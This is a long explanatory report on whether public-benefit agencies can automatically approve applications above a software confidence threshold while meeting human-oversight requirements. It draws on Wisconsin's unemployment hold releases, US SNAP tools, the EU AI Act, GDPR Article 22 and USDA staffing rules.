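# Automatic approval of public benefits above a confidence threshold, and whether it can meet requirements for meaningful human oversight

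## How approval by confidence score works

Public agencies pay benefits such as food aid, unemployment insurance and health coverage to people who meet legal conditions. Traditionally a caseworker, the official who examines an application and may decide it, checks each one before any money is paid. Some agencies now give part of that work to software. The software attaches a confidence score to its output, a number meant to express how likely that output is to be right, and the agency sets an approval threshold. An application that scores at or above the threshold gets automatic approval, which means the benefit starts without a person examining the case. An application that scores below it becomes a deferred case and goes to a caseworker, so the software in this design never refuses anyone.

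### One application, step by step

Suppose a mother of two applies online for a monthly food benefit and uploads photographs of her pay stubs. Optical character recognition software, which turns images of documents into text, reads the wage figure and enters it in her file. Michigan's health and human services department uses such a tool and lets staff verify the result afterwards, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A misread digit can do a lot of damage because every later step treats the figure as correct.

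The software then compares her answers with other records, such as wage reports from employers or files from other benefit programs, and checks for fraud. Wisconsin's unemployment agency verifies applicants' identities with questions about their credit history, and it screens for foreign internet addresses and for bank accounts that appear on more than one application, according to StateScoop's *Google’s AI helped Wisconsin clear unemployment backlog*. Mismatches often have innocent causes, such as people reporting slightly different incomes on different forms. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* warns that such small discrepancies can cause eligible people to lose benefits. Under a threshold design, a mismatch should instead lower the score and send the case to a caseworker, so the applicant waits longer but doesn't lose the benefit.

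The scoring step gives the applicant's completed file a confidence score of, say, 0.97. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so the system approves her application and schedules the first payment. If one pay stub had been illegible, the score might have been 0.88, and a caseworker would have phoned her, asked for a better copy and decided the case.

The agency controls the system mainly by setting the threshold. Lowering it raises coverage, the share of all applications that the system decides alone, but also increases the number of wrongful approvals, which go to people who do not meet the conditions of the benefit.

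### Fixed rules and learned models

A score of 0.97 can mean quite different things depending on what produced it.

Some eligibility tests are fixed rules. If the law sets an income limit for a household of three, the software compares the applicant's income with the limit and returns yes or no. An official can trace the answer to the legal provision behind it. The rule itself contains no uncertainty, so any confidence score on its output must come from the inputs: how legible the pay stub was, how closely the name matched the wage record, and how many points the designers chose to deduct for a discrepancy. Automatic decisions like these are already common in Medicaid, the public health coverage for people on low incomes. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, report that 48 states could decide Medicaid applications in real time by May 2024, and that in 28 of them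 these decisions were mostly automated.

Developers train a learned model on a large set of past cases and caseworkers' decisions on them, rather than writing a list of rules. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. For a new case, the model estimates how likely approval would have been, and this estimate is the confidence score. The score can be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of cases scored 0.95 should turn out right.

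The model therefore learns to match past decisions rather than the law, and many of those decisions contained mistakes. Ho and colleagues note that 45% of denials in the main US food aid program in 2023 were improper. Some had only procedural faults, such as inadequate notice, which would not distort what a model learns about who is eligible. Others were wrong on the substance, and a model trained on them would treat them as correct answers.

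The US Department of Labor's 2012 handbook on unemployment insurance allows automated determinations on certain limited issues, such as whether a claimant is looking for work, provided that the facts lead to only one conclusion. A fixed rule can meet that condition, but a score of 0.95 from a learned model means that the facts may lead to another conclusion about one time in twenty.

Many systems combine fixed rules with a model. A sensible design applies the rules first and uses the model only for questions they don't settle, but the agency then has to know which part of the system a given score describes.

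### Wisconsin's unemployment holds

Wisconsin provides a well-documented precedent for approval by a learned score. When the state's Department of Workforce Development could not verify some point in an unemployment claim, it placed a hold on the account, which stopped the claim until staff resolved the hold. Holds accumulated during the pandemic, and in late November 2020 the department counted 98,915 of them, affecting claims from 65,348 people. The department hired Google and a subcontractor, SpringML, to train models on 2.9 million earlier hold resolutions.

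Auditors for the Wisconsin Legislature described the procedure in December 2021. The models scored each prediction between 0 and 1, and the department considered releasing only holds that scored above 0.7 on one model or 0.8 on another. Staff decided which holds to release as a batch, calculated the batch's projected error rate, and asked managers to approve the release. Between December 2020 and June 2021, the department released 169,257 holds this way, about 6% of all the holds it removed that fiscal year. The remaining holds stayed in place for staff to work through, and the department said the models' results led to no denials.

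A manager who approved a batch relied on two figures, the number of holds and the projected share of releases that would be mistakes. In the week of December 11 to 18, 2020, the department released 45,913 holds at projected error rates of 22.7% to 23.7%, so it could expect more than 10,000 of those releases to be mistakes. Not every mistaken release led to a payment, because removing a hold does not by itself establish that a benefit is due. The department became stricter as the backlog shrank, and by late 2021 it was accepting projected error rates of 2.2% to 4.1%.

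The auditors and the department disagreed about who had made the decisions. The auditors found that the department had not shown that anyone reviewed each individual or each hold. The department replied that its own civil servants had made the discretionary decisions at all times, and a later announcement from the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development credited the tool's success to a "human-in-the-loop methodology". Both accounts fit the facts, since people did approve the releases. But a manager who approves the release of 45,913 holds at once is judging an error rate, and the procedure did not require anyone to assess an individual claimant. Ho and colleagues quote a Wisconsin official who later claimed that the AI "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" and made no mistakes. That claim is hard to reconcile with the department's own projections.

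### Looking before and looking afterwards

The auditors looked for case-level review, in which a person examines an individual application before the decision takes effect, but did not find it. The department had a form of system-level oversight, in which people set up, monitor, correct and can stop the system without examining each case. A threshold design provides case-level review for the deferred cases and relies on system-level oversight for the rest.

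A person can still override the system by replacing or reversing its output in a particular case. This is easy when the system has deferred the case, because a caseworker already has the file open. An automatic approval can be overridden only after someone notices a problem, and by then the benefit has started. In an audit, staff or outside reviewers look for such problems systematically by examining a sample of decisions that have already taken effect.

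So if a person can only look afterwards, does a person control the decision?

There is a decent case that automatic approval above a threshold can meet requirements for meaningful human oversight, because people chose the threshold, can know roughly how many mistakes it will let through, and can raise it at any time. Having a person read every file doesn't guarantee the right decision either. In 2019, before Wisconsin had its models, administrative law judges reversed 35% of the determinations that claimants appealed, although this figure overstates the general error rate because appealed cases are more doubtful than average.

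The first argument against relying on later audits is that they cannot always undo a wrong approval. Wisconsin law treats an overpayment from a wrongly released hold as the department's own error, and the department may not collect it. An audit there could improve later releases but could not recover money already overpaid. Audits can therefore give the department some control over the rate of mistakes, but not over what happens to a particular applicant.

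Later review can also fail to provide meaningful oversight. Michigan introduced its MiDAS system in 2013 to automate the review of unemployment cases, and used it to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that people could get a human to look at their case only by appealing, and that this review was meaningless because nobody could explain the system's determinations.

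MiDAS was used to accuse people, whereas a threshold system is used to grant benefits, which is much less dangerous to the person concerned. But wrongful grants are harder to discover. People who are falsely accused have every reason to appeal, while those who receive a benefit by mistake have no reason to and may not know about the mistake. Complaints will therefore reveal very few wrongful approvals, and an agency that wants to find them has to search for them itself.

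### Why agencies want such systems

Most of the pressure comes from having more applications than staff can process. Early in the pandemic, new unemployment claims rose to 11 to 33 times their earlier level, and the share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from about 90% to nearly 50%, according to Ho and colleagues. Delays continued after the emergency. States must deliver benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid formerly called food stamps, within 30 days, but in 2023 twenty states met that deadline less than 80% of the time. Alaska had 142 people processing SNAP applications and said it needed nearly 200.

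Caseloads will get heavier in 2027 because SNAP and Medicaid will apply stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often. States also have to cover more of SNAP's administrative costs, since the federal share fell from 50% to 25% in October 2026 (Michigan Capitol Confidential, *Michigan’s SNAP administration costs to jump $94 million*, 2026). From October 2027, many states will also have to pay part of the benefits if they make too many payment errors (Lieb, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026). Even Nevada, where errors were already rare, approved a $2.1 million contract in January 2026 to reduce them further (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year*).

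### What US states are adopting

The tools states are buying for SNAP in 2026 mostly look for mistakes. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications before benefits go out. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, which combines AI with rules-based indicators to flag inconsistencies before a case is approved. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how much staff time false flags waste.

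Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS, which markets it as a way to reduce errors from honest mistakes and fraud. The product assigns potential errors a risk score so that workers can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to lower the state's error rate.

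Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that these tools assist caseworkers and that staff make the decisions. Federal rules largely require this. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization*, a brief from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, reports that as of November 2024 software could scan documents and match data once a state had notified the federal agency, but only civil servants could interview applicants and determine eligibility.

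Whether a tool assists or decides is clearer from what happens to a case that no staff member examines than from the agency's own label, which is weak evidence. In Michigan, the case waits for an eligibility specialist to decide it, while under automatic approval the payment goes out.

Some tools fall between these. In 2021, Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare SNAP renewals for staff. When the bot found that a renewal needed no review, workers did not have to verify its work, though they might still have to follow up with the client. Nevada has worked with Google on a tool that reads the transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommends a decision. It reportedly cuts the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes. Officials stress that a person reviews every decision, but in five minutes a reviewer could easily accept the tool's recommendation without checking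 it properly, a tendency known as automation bias.

Risk scores and confidence scores both sort cases by how likely an error is, but a high risk score sends a case to a person, while a high confidence score lets it skip human review. An agency that already scores its whole caseload for risk would therefore need little new software to start approving low-risk cases automatically. The obstacles are mostly legal and procedural.

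### An invented agency

In this invented example, an agency receives 100,000 applications a year, 80,000 of them from eligible people, and sets its approval threshold at 0.95.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 58,800 | 1,200 | 60,000 |
| Sent to caseworkers | 21,200 | 18,800 | 40,000 |
| All applications | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Coverage is 60%, so caseworkers read 40,000 files instead of 100,000. Of the automatic approvals, 2% (1,200) are wrongful. This rate is compatible with a threshold of 0.95 because most of the approved cases score well above it. The same 1,200 people are 6% of all ineligible applicants.

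Caseworkers have fewer cases to review, but a larger share of them come from ineligible people. Ineligible people make up 20% of all applicants and 47% of the deferred cases, because the system has already approved most of the easy cases. The deferred cases also include 21,200 eligible people, more than a quarter of all those who qualify, who still have to wait for a caseworker.

A real agency could not fill in this table from its own records. On the day of the decisions it would know only the right-hand column of the first two rows, 60,000 approved and 40,000 deferred. Over time, caseworkers would sort the deferred cases into eligible and not eligible. But the agency could not identify any of the 1,200 ineligible applicants receiving benefits among the 60,000 until someone reviewed some of the approved files.

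## Checking the design against European Union law

Suppose the invented agency, with its 60,000 automatic approvals a year, is in a European Union (EU) member state. Two EU laws are relevant to its design. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act, 2024) regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates the use of personal data, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone. A design can satisfy one law and break the other, because the AI Act mostly concerns whether people can oversee a system while it runs, while Article 22 depends on whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision about a particular applicant.

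### Is it an AI system?

Apart from its outright bans, the AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, and software must be an AI system before it can be a high-risk one. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only carries out rules that people wrote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also confirm that an automated decision-making system is not necessarily an AI system. A program that only compares a household's income with the legal limit is therefore probably outside the Act.

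Few agencies will be able to rely on this. A rule-based system isn't necessarily outside the Act, which can also cover expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge encoded by human specialists. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, includes them in a list of AI technologies. Most real designs also contain some learned component. The European Commission proposes to assess several AI components as one system if they jointly have a material influence on an individual decision, so an agency couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its software into modules that each seem harmless.

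A harder case is a system that uses optical character recognition to read pay stubs and fixed rules for everything else. Converting scans into text is one of the Commission's standard examples of a low-risk task, but the draft does not exempt functions that feed outputs with a material influence on a benefit application. A misread wage figure could decide the case, so an agency using this design should not assume that the system is exempt.

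### Point 5(a) of Annex III

Under point 5(a) of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, intend to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission's draft counts unemployment, sickness, housing and minimum income benefits among these benefits, but not tax remission.

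The European Commission considers a system high-risk even if it only grants benefits after a positive evaluation and never refuses anyone. This is because the evaluation may be wrong, and the authority may later revoke the benefit or reclaim money that the person has already spent.

Describing the threshold as a sorting tool that only decides which cases need a caseworker wouldn't keep the system out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that assesses healthcare applications to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth. That system is high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward the application, because the preliminary assessment is a decisive step. A tool that only identifies the office or official responsible for an application is outside point 5(a) because it doesn't evaluate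 eligibility, but an approval threshold sorts applications by eligibility. Another example on the page, very close to the design in question, is a system that processes application data, checks them against external databases and generates a decision on eligibility.

Keeping a person in the process would not change the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. Tools that only flag irregular applications for an official to investigate are also high-risk in the Commission's view. The error-finding software that US states are buying for food aid would probably fall under point 5(a) if a European agency used it.

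### The Article 6(3) exceptions

A system on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status if it meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The provider decides for itself whether the system meets a condition and must document that assessment. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that the Commission would exempt | Automatic approval above a threshold |
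|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Translating a benefit application | Scores the application and decides it |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in an official's finished work | No official has done the work |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Analyzing completed eligibility checks for quality assurance | Produces outcomes in live cases |
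| Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker references to the relevant law | Replaces the assessment instead of preparing it |

None of the four conditions fits. The European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and its draft treats assigning a score to data as more than a narrow procedural task.

None of the exceptions apply if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health or economic situation. A learned model that estimates from an applicant's wage history whether she qualifies very likely profiles her. A fixed comparison of her declared income with a limit is less clearly profiling, because the Commission accepts that simply classifying people by known characteristics is not necessarily profiling.

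Agencies that automate gradually can lose their grounds for an exemption. Of the four exempted benefit tools on the European Commission's page, three qualify partly because a case handler checks the output. Software that summarizes medical reports, for example, is exempt on the understanding that the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. If the agency later uses the summary as an input to automatic approval, that ground for exemption no longer applies. Under Article 25, an agency that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can also take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a user's.

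All these examples come from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on May 19, 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but no final version had appeared by early December. The final version won't be binding either, as only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Still, the classification of automatic approval doesn't depend much on the draft, because the words "grant" and "evaluate the eligibility" are in Annex III itself.

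### What Article 14 requires

Once the system counts as high-risk, Article 14 governs human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reflects the 2026 amendments, which did not change this Article.

Paragraph 1 obliges providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". It requires oversight of the system and doesn't mention individual outputs. A test before launch would not be enough, since the oversight has to continue while the system runs. An April audit of March approvals could count towards it, provided the auditors can act on what they find.

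Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Losses of public money are not on this list, so an agency that measures only its rate of wrongful approvals does not measure enough. If the score sends eligible immigrants to a caseworker more often because their documents come from abroad, they wait longer for their money, and the agency has a discrimination problem even though its software never refuses anyone. Checking for this can require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally protects very strictly. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers (people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, here the agency) use such data to detect bias where this is strictly necessary and other data won't do.

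Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Automatic approval poses less risk to applicants than a system that can also refuse them. But its autonomy is about as high as it can be, since nobody reviews the score before payment, and the context is one in which many people depend on the money. The agency can therefore vary its oversight, but it can't treat a system as exempt simply because it only grants benefits. A single heating grant of €100 needs less oversight than a disability pension that the agency might try to reclaim years later.

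The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a threshold design, the provider might build in a log and a control for the threshold, and specify that the agency must sample approved cases every week.

Paragraph 4 sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". There are five clauses.

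Clause (a) concerns understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, including for anomalies. Supervisors need to know for which applicants the score is poorly calibrated. A single accuracy figure for the whole caseload can hide that a score of 0.95 is much less reliable for some groups, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes.

Clause (b) requires awareness of automation bias, "in particular" where the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions. This matters for caseworkers who can see the score of a deferred case, and also for managers who, like Wisconsin's, see only totals and a projected error rate.

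Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. For a confidence score, this means knowing whether fixed rules or a learned model produced it, because that determines what the score measures.

Clause (d), the difficult one, requires that overseers be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Clause (e) requires a way to intervene or to stop the system, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This is technically easy, because the agency can switch off automatic approval and send every file to caseworkers. But the invented agency has enough staff for only 40,000 of its 100,000 files a year. Without a reserve of trained people, stopping the system would leave eligible applicants waiting for months. Managers who know this will hesitate to press the button, so it would provide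 little oversight.

Paragraph 5 of the Article sets a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The Article sets no comparable requirement for systems that grant benefits.

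### Can anyone override an approval that nobody sees?

On one reading of Article 14, system-level oversight is enough, provided that people can reverse any wrong approval. On the other, the Article requires case-level review, because otherwise people would formally have the power in clause (d) but could not use it in practice.

Paragraph 5 is good evidence for the system-level reading. For biometric identification, the legislature added a rule, introduced with the words "in addition", that nobody may act on an output until two people have confirmed it. If paragraph 4 already required someone to confirm every output, paragraph 5 would add only the second person. A supporter of the case-level reading could reply that this is all it adds. But it would be odd for paragraph 5 to spell out the ban on acting before confirmation if that ban already applied to every high-risk system.

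Other parts of the Act support the same reading. Under paragraph 3, the level of autonomy can vary between high-risk systems. The power to "reverse" an output makes most sense if the output has already had some effect. The European Commission describes benefit systems "taking or supporting decisions" and explains that a high-risk classification doesn't prohibit a system's use. If every approval needed a person's confirmation, no high-risk system could take a decision, and the word "taking" would not apply to any of them.

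The case-level reading rests on the ordinary meaning of clause (d). To decide whether to disregard an output in a particular situation, a person must know that the output exists and know something about the situation. The invented agency's staff will know nothing about 60,000 of its applicants on the day the system approves them, so their right to reverse those approvals is then of little practical use.

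Paragraph 2 also supports an argument against late oversight. In the Commission's account, a wrongful approval is dangerous partly because the authority later takes the benefit away and demands the money back. If the agency corrects its mistakes this way, late oversight causes the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. An agency can avoid this by correcting wrongful approvals only for future payments. Wisconsin's bar on collecting such overpayments is a weakness in protecting public money, but it would count in the design's favor under Article 14(2).

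Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has come closest to an official answer. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) discusses an automatic system for granting aid to families and concludes that it needs a "human in the loop", with a public official validating the amount the system proposes. For high-risk uses in general, AESIA does not particularly recommend oversight after the fact, because the impact on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

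This counts against automatic approval, but perhaps less than it first appears. The guide isn't legally binding. The imagined system also determines how much each family gets and can lead to refusals, and one of AESIA's reasons is that the system only makes proposals and there is no hurry. A system that approves a standard benefit in full, for people who would otherwise wait weeks for it, differs on both points. The guide also lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, and calls for a way to reverse the action if the deployer chooses later oversight.

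On the text alone, the system-level reading is better. But clause (d) requires more than a monthly report on error rates. At a minimum, supervisors need to be able to open any approved case, reverse the approval, and exclude a type of case from automatic approval, for example all applications from a district where an employer has been submitting false wage records. A short delay between approval and first payment would make the power to reverse more effective, because supervisors could use it before the money goes out. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist for human oversight is useful here.

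No court could have settled the matter, because Article 14 does not yet apply to benefit systems. The European Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Technical standards may settle more in practice, because a provider that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to comply. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. According to AESIA, one of the standards in preparation covers logging, transparency and human oversight. An agency that chooses its design now may find that it does not fit the final guidelines or standards.

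### The agency's own duties

Article 14 mainly imposes duties on the provider. The agency has separate duties as deployer, and it also has the provider's duties if it builds the system itself.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the hardest of these to provide in a threshold design. An analyst who notices that the error rate has doubled lacks authority if only a quarterly committee can raise the threshold. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six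 months. That is a short time in benefits administration, where the agency may not discover a mistake until the person renews a claim, so it would do well to keep the score, the model version and the threshold for as long as it could revoke the approval.

Article 26 also requires the agency to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This requirement covers approved applicants, who might otherwise never learn that no official read their application.

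Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment must cover the people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight measures, and what the agency will do if those risks occur, including how it will handle complaints. The agency must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. So an agency that relies on the system-level reading of Article 14 has to put its oversight arrangements in writing and show them to its regulator before it starts. Since the 2026 amendments, it may refer to or include the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of writing the same material again.

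Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. People who receive the full benefit will rarely have a reason to invoke it, but those who receive too little might, and so might applicants whom a caseworker refused after seeing a low score.

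### When the AI Act's duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The regulation was published in the Official Journal only nine days before the original date. The postponement covers Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27.

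The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules doesn't formally cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter and became applicable in August 2026. But that right applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules in Article 6 don't apply until December 2027. Applicants therefore probably can't use Article 86 against a benefits agency before then, though a claimant's lawyer could argue otherwise.

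Agencies that already run such a system have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in service before December 2, 2027 only if their designs change significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the designs have not changed. The Commission's draft guidelines were written before the amendment and still give August 2, 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, so they are out of date on this point.

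These dates give agencies an incentive to launch before the deadline. An agency that launches a system in November 2027 gets more than two and a half years without the Act's oversight duties, while one that launches a month later must meet them from the start. The European Parliament and Council also extended the grace period to further units of a type and model that was lawfully on the market or in service before the deadline, as long as the design remains unchanged. It is unclear how much an agency could alter a system without losing this protection. Retraining the same model on newer cases might not count as a significant change in design, but turning a tool that recommends approval into one that grants it very probably would.

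### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

None of these delays affects the GDPR. Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, including those that rely on profiling, if the decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The provision doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to software that follows fixed rules, even if that software is simple enough to fall outside the AI Act.

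Whether Article 22 applies depends first on whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, wrote in its 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's result without any influence on it. Real involvement requires someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

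Automatic approval fails this test, since no person touches the case. Having a manager sign off approvals in batches, as Wisconsin did with its holds, would not help, because the manager would not have considered the relevant data on any of the claimants. Choosing the threshold carefully makes no difference here, because people decided only the policy and the software made the individual decisions. System-level oversight may well be enough for Article 14, but it doesn't take a decision out of Article 22.

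The Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, had given someone a poor score, and a bank refused them a loan after receiving it. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court was concerned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would not count as the decision-maker.

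The SCHUFA judgment changes little for the approved cases, because a score that meets the 0.95 threshold already settles the outcome, whoever calculates it. It matters more for the deferred cases, even though a caseworker decides them. If caseworkers can see the scores and refuse nearly everyone below 0.4, the score may effectively determine those refusals too. The judgment concerned contracts, so applying it to benefits is an extension, but its reasoning carries over easily. An agency should therefore record how often its caseworkers decide against the score.

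### Whether a favorable decision counts

Article 22 of the GDPR appears to cover favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, although a person who gets what she asked for seems to need no protection. The examples in recital 71 are an automatic refusal of credit and online recruitment without human involvement.

The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't limit the rule to unfavorable decisions. It refers to "legal effects", and a grant creates a legal entitlement. The Working Party's examples of legal effects include entitlement to a social benefit as well as denial of one. The EU directive on data protection in policing, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, has an equivalent provision in Article 11, which refers to an "adverse legal effect". The legislature evidently knew how to limit the rule to unfavorable decisions and didn't do so in the GDPR.

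Even if Article 22 did not cover claims granted in full, it would still cover many approvals. The software may approve a claim but set the amount too low or the start date too late, which for the claimant is a partial refusal. An agency could reduce this problem by automating only approvals of the full amount requested, but it would be unwise to design the system on the assumption that Article 22 doesn't cover favorable decisions. The Court in SCHUFA described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the individual invokes it, so a data protection authority could act even if no recipient complained.

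### The need for a law

Article 22(2) permits solely automated decisions in three situations. The first, necessity for a contract, doesn't apply to statutory benefits. Explicit consent is hardly more useful, because an applicant who needs the money to buy food cannot freely consent to the agency's conditions. The remaining option is authorization by an EU or national law that applies to the agency and itself lays down suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. An internal policy is not enough, however good its safeguards are. Some member states have passed laws that authorize automated benefit decisions, and their terms differ.

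In SCHUFA, the Court drew on recital 71 to explain that such a law must oblige the agency to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimize the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. People must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Most of these requirements resemble those in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the right to human intervention belongs to the individual applicant. Under the GDPR, the agency therefore has to offer human review of a case to any applicant who asks for it, even if it doesn't review every case in advance.

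Benefits for sick or disabled people are further restricted by Article 22(4), which generally bars solely automated decisions based on health data and other especially sensitive information. The only exceptions are where the person has given explicit consent or where the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of law, and both require suitable safeguards. A general law that allows automated administrative decisions may not be specific enough for a disability pension.

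In November 2025, the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them, and would have relaxed the condition for contracts. The regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties does not include these changes. It amends only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, and it confirms that the GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act. The proposal would not have helped a benefits agency much, because it kept the condition that a law must authorize the decision and lay down safeguards. An agency without such a law would still have needed a person with real influence over the decision in every case.

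## Checking the design against rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

Rules outside the EU differ on whether the invented agency's design is allowed. Automatic approval with a later audit violates the staffing rules for US food aid. Canada's federal government allows it for decisions with a low or moderate impact. The United Kingdom allows it for most benefits if applicants can have a person review the decision afterwards. New York twice enacted provisions on human review and repealed them before they took effect, but a separate rule that protects public employees' work may still block the design there.

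### Who may certify a household for US food aid

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP, and the states run it. Federal law requires states to use merit staff, meaning public employees hired through a civil service system based on ability, to certify households for benefits. USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) traces the requirement to section 11(e)(6) of the Food and Nutrition Act and 7 CFR 272.4(a). Only merit staff may interview applicants, and only they may carry out the step most relevant to automatic approval, "determining households' eligibility and benefit levels".

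USDA lets other people help but keeps them out of the decision. Contractors, for example, may scan documents and match data, but they may not enter anything in the eligibility system that could affect the outcome. USDA is cautious because some states had used contractors in certification, which led to complicated handoffs between workers who often didn't know the program well. The resulting failures cost the federal government a lot of money and harmed many applicants.

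A state that gives reserved tasks to other people risks losing federal money for its administrative costs. That threat is weaker now that the federal government pays a smaller share of those costs.

### What the 2025 automation memo allows

These staffing rules were written for human workers. The main guidance on software is USDA's memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, revised on February 24, 2025. How much permission a state needs depends on what the software does.

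To introduce bots that follow fixed rules and resemble examples USDA has already accepted, the state only has to notify USDA of a "major change" at least 120 days in advance. The state needs USDA's approval before it introduces any AI, or any other advanced automation that is not among those examples. If a technology would implement a policy contrary to the Food and Nutrition Act, the state needs a demonstration waiver, which permits an experiment only if the state evaluates it thoroughly and it doesn't add to costs.

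One example USDA accepts is a Georgia bot that prepares certain renewals when applicants have sent in all their documents electronically. The bot fills in the information and flags mismatches, but a merit worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. USDA describes the bot's role as "to prepare, but not certify".

Bots in Illinois and New Mexico go further. Households on SNAP have to file periodic reports on their circumstances, and the bots process a report without a worker if it is complete and shows no changes. All other reports go to a merit worker. Processing the unchanged reports this way is the closest example in the memo to automatic approval, because benefits continue without an official reading the report. But the bots apply a fixed condition instead of a confidence score, and the households are already in the program.

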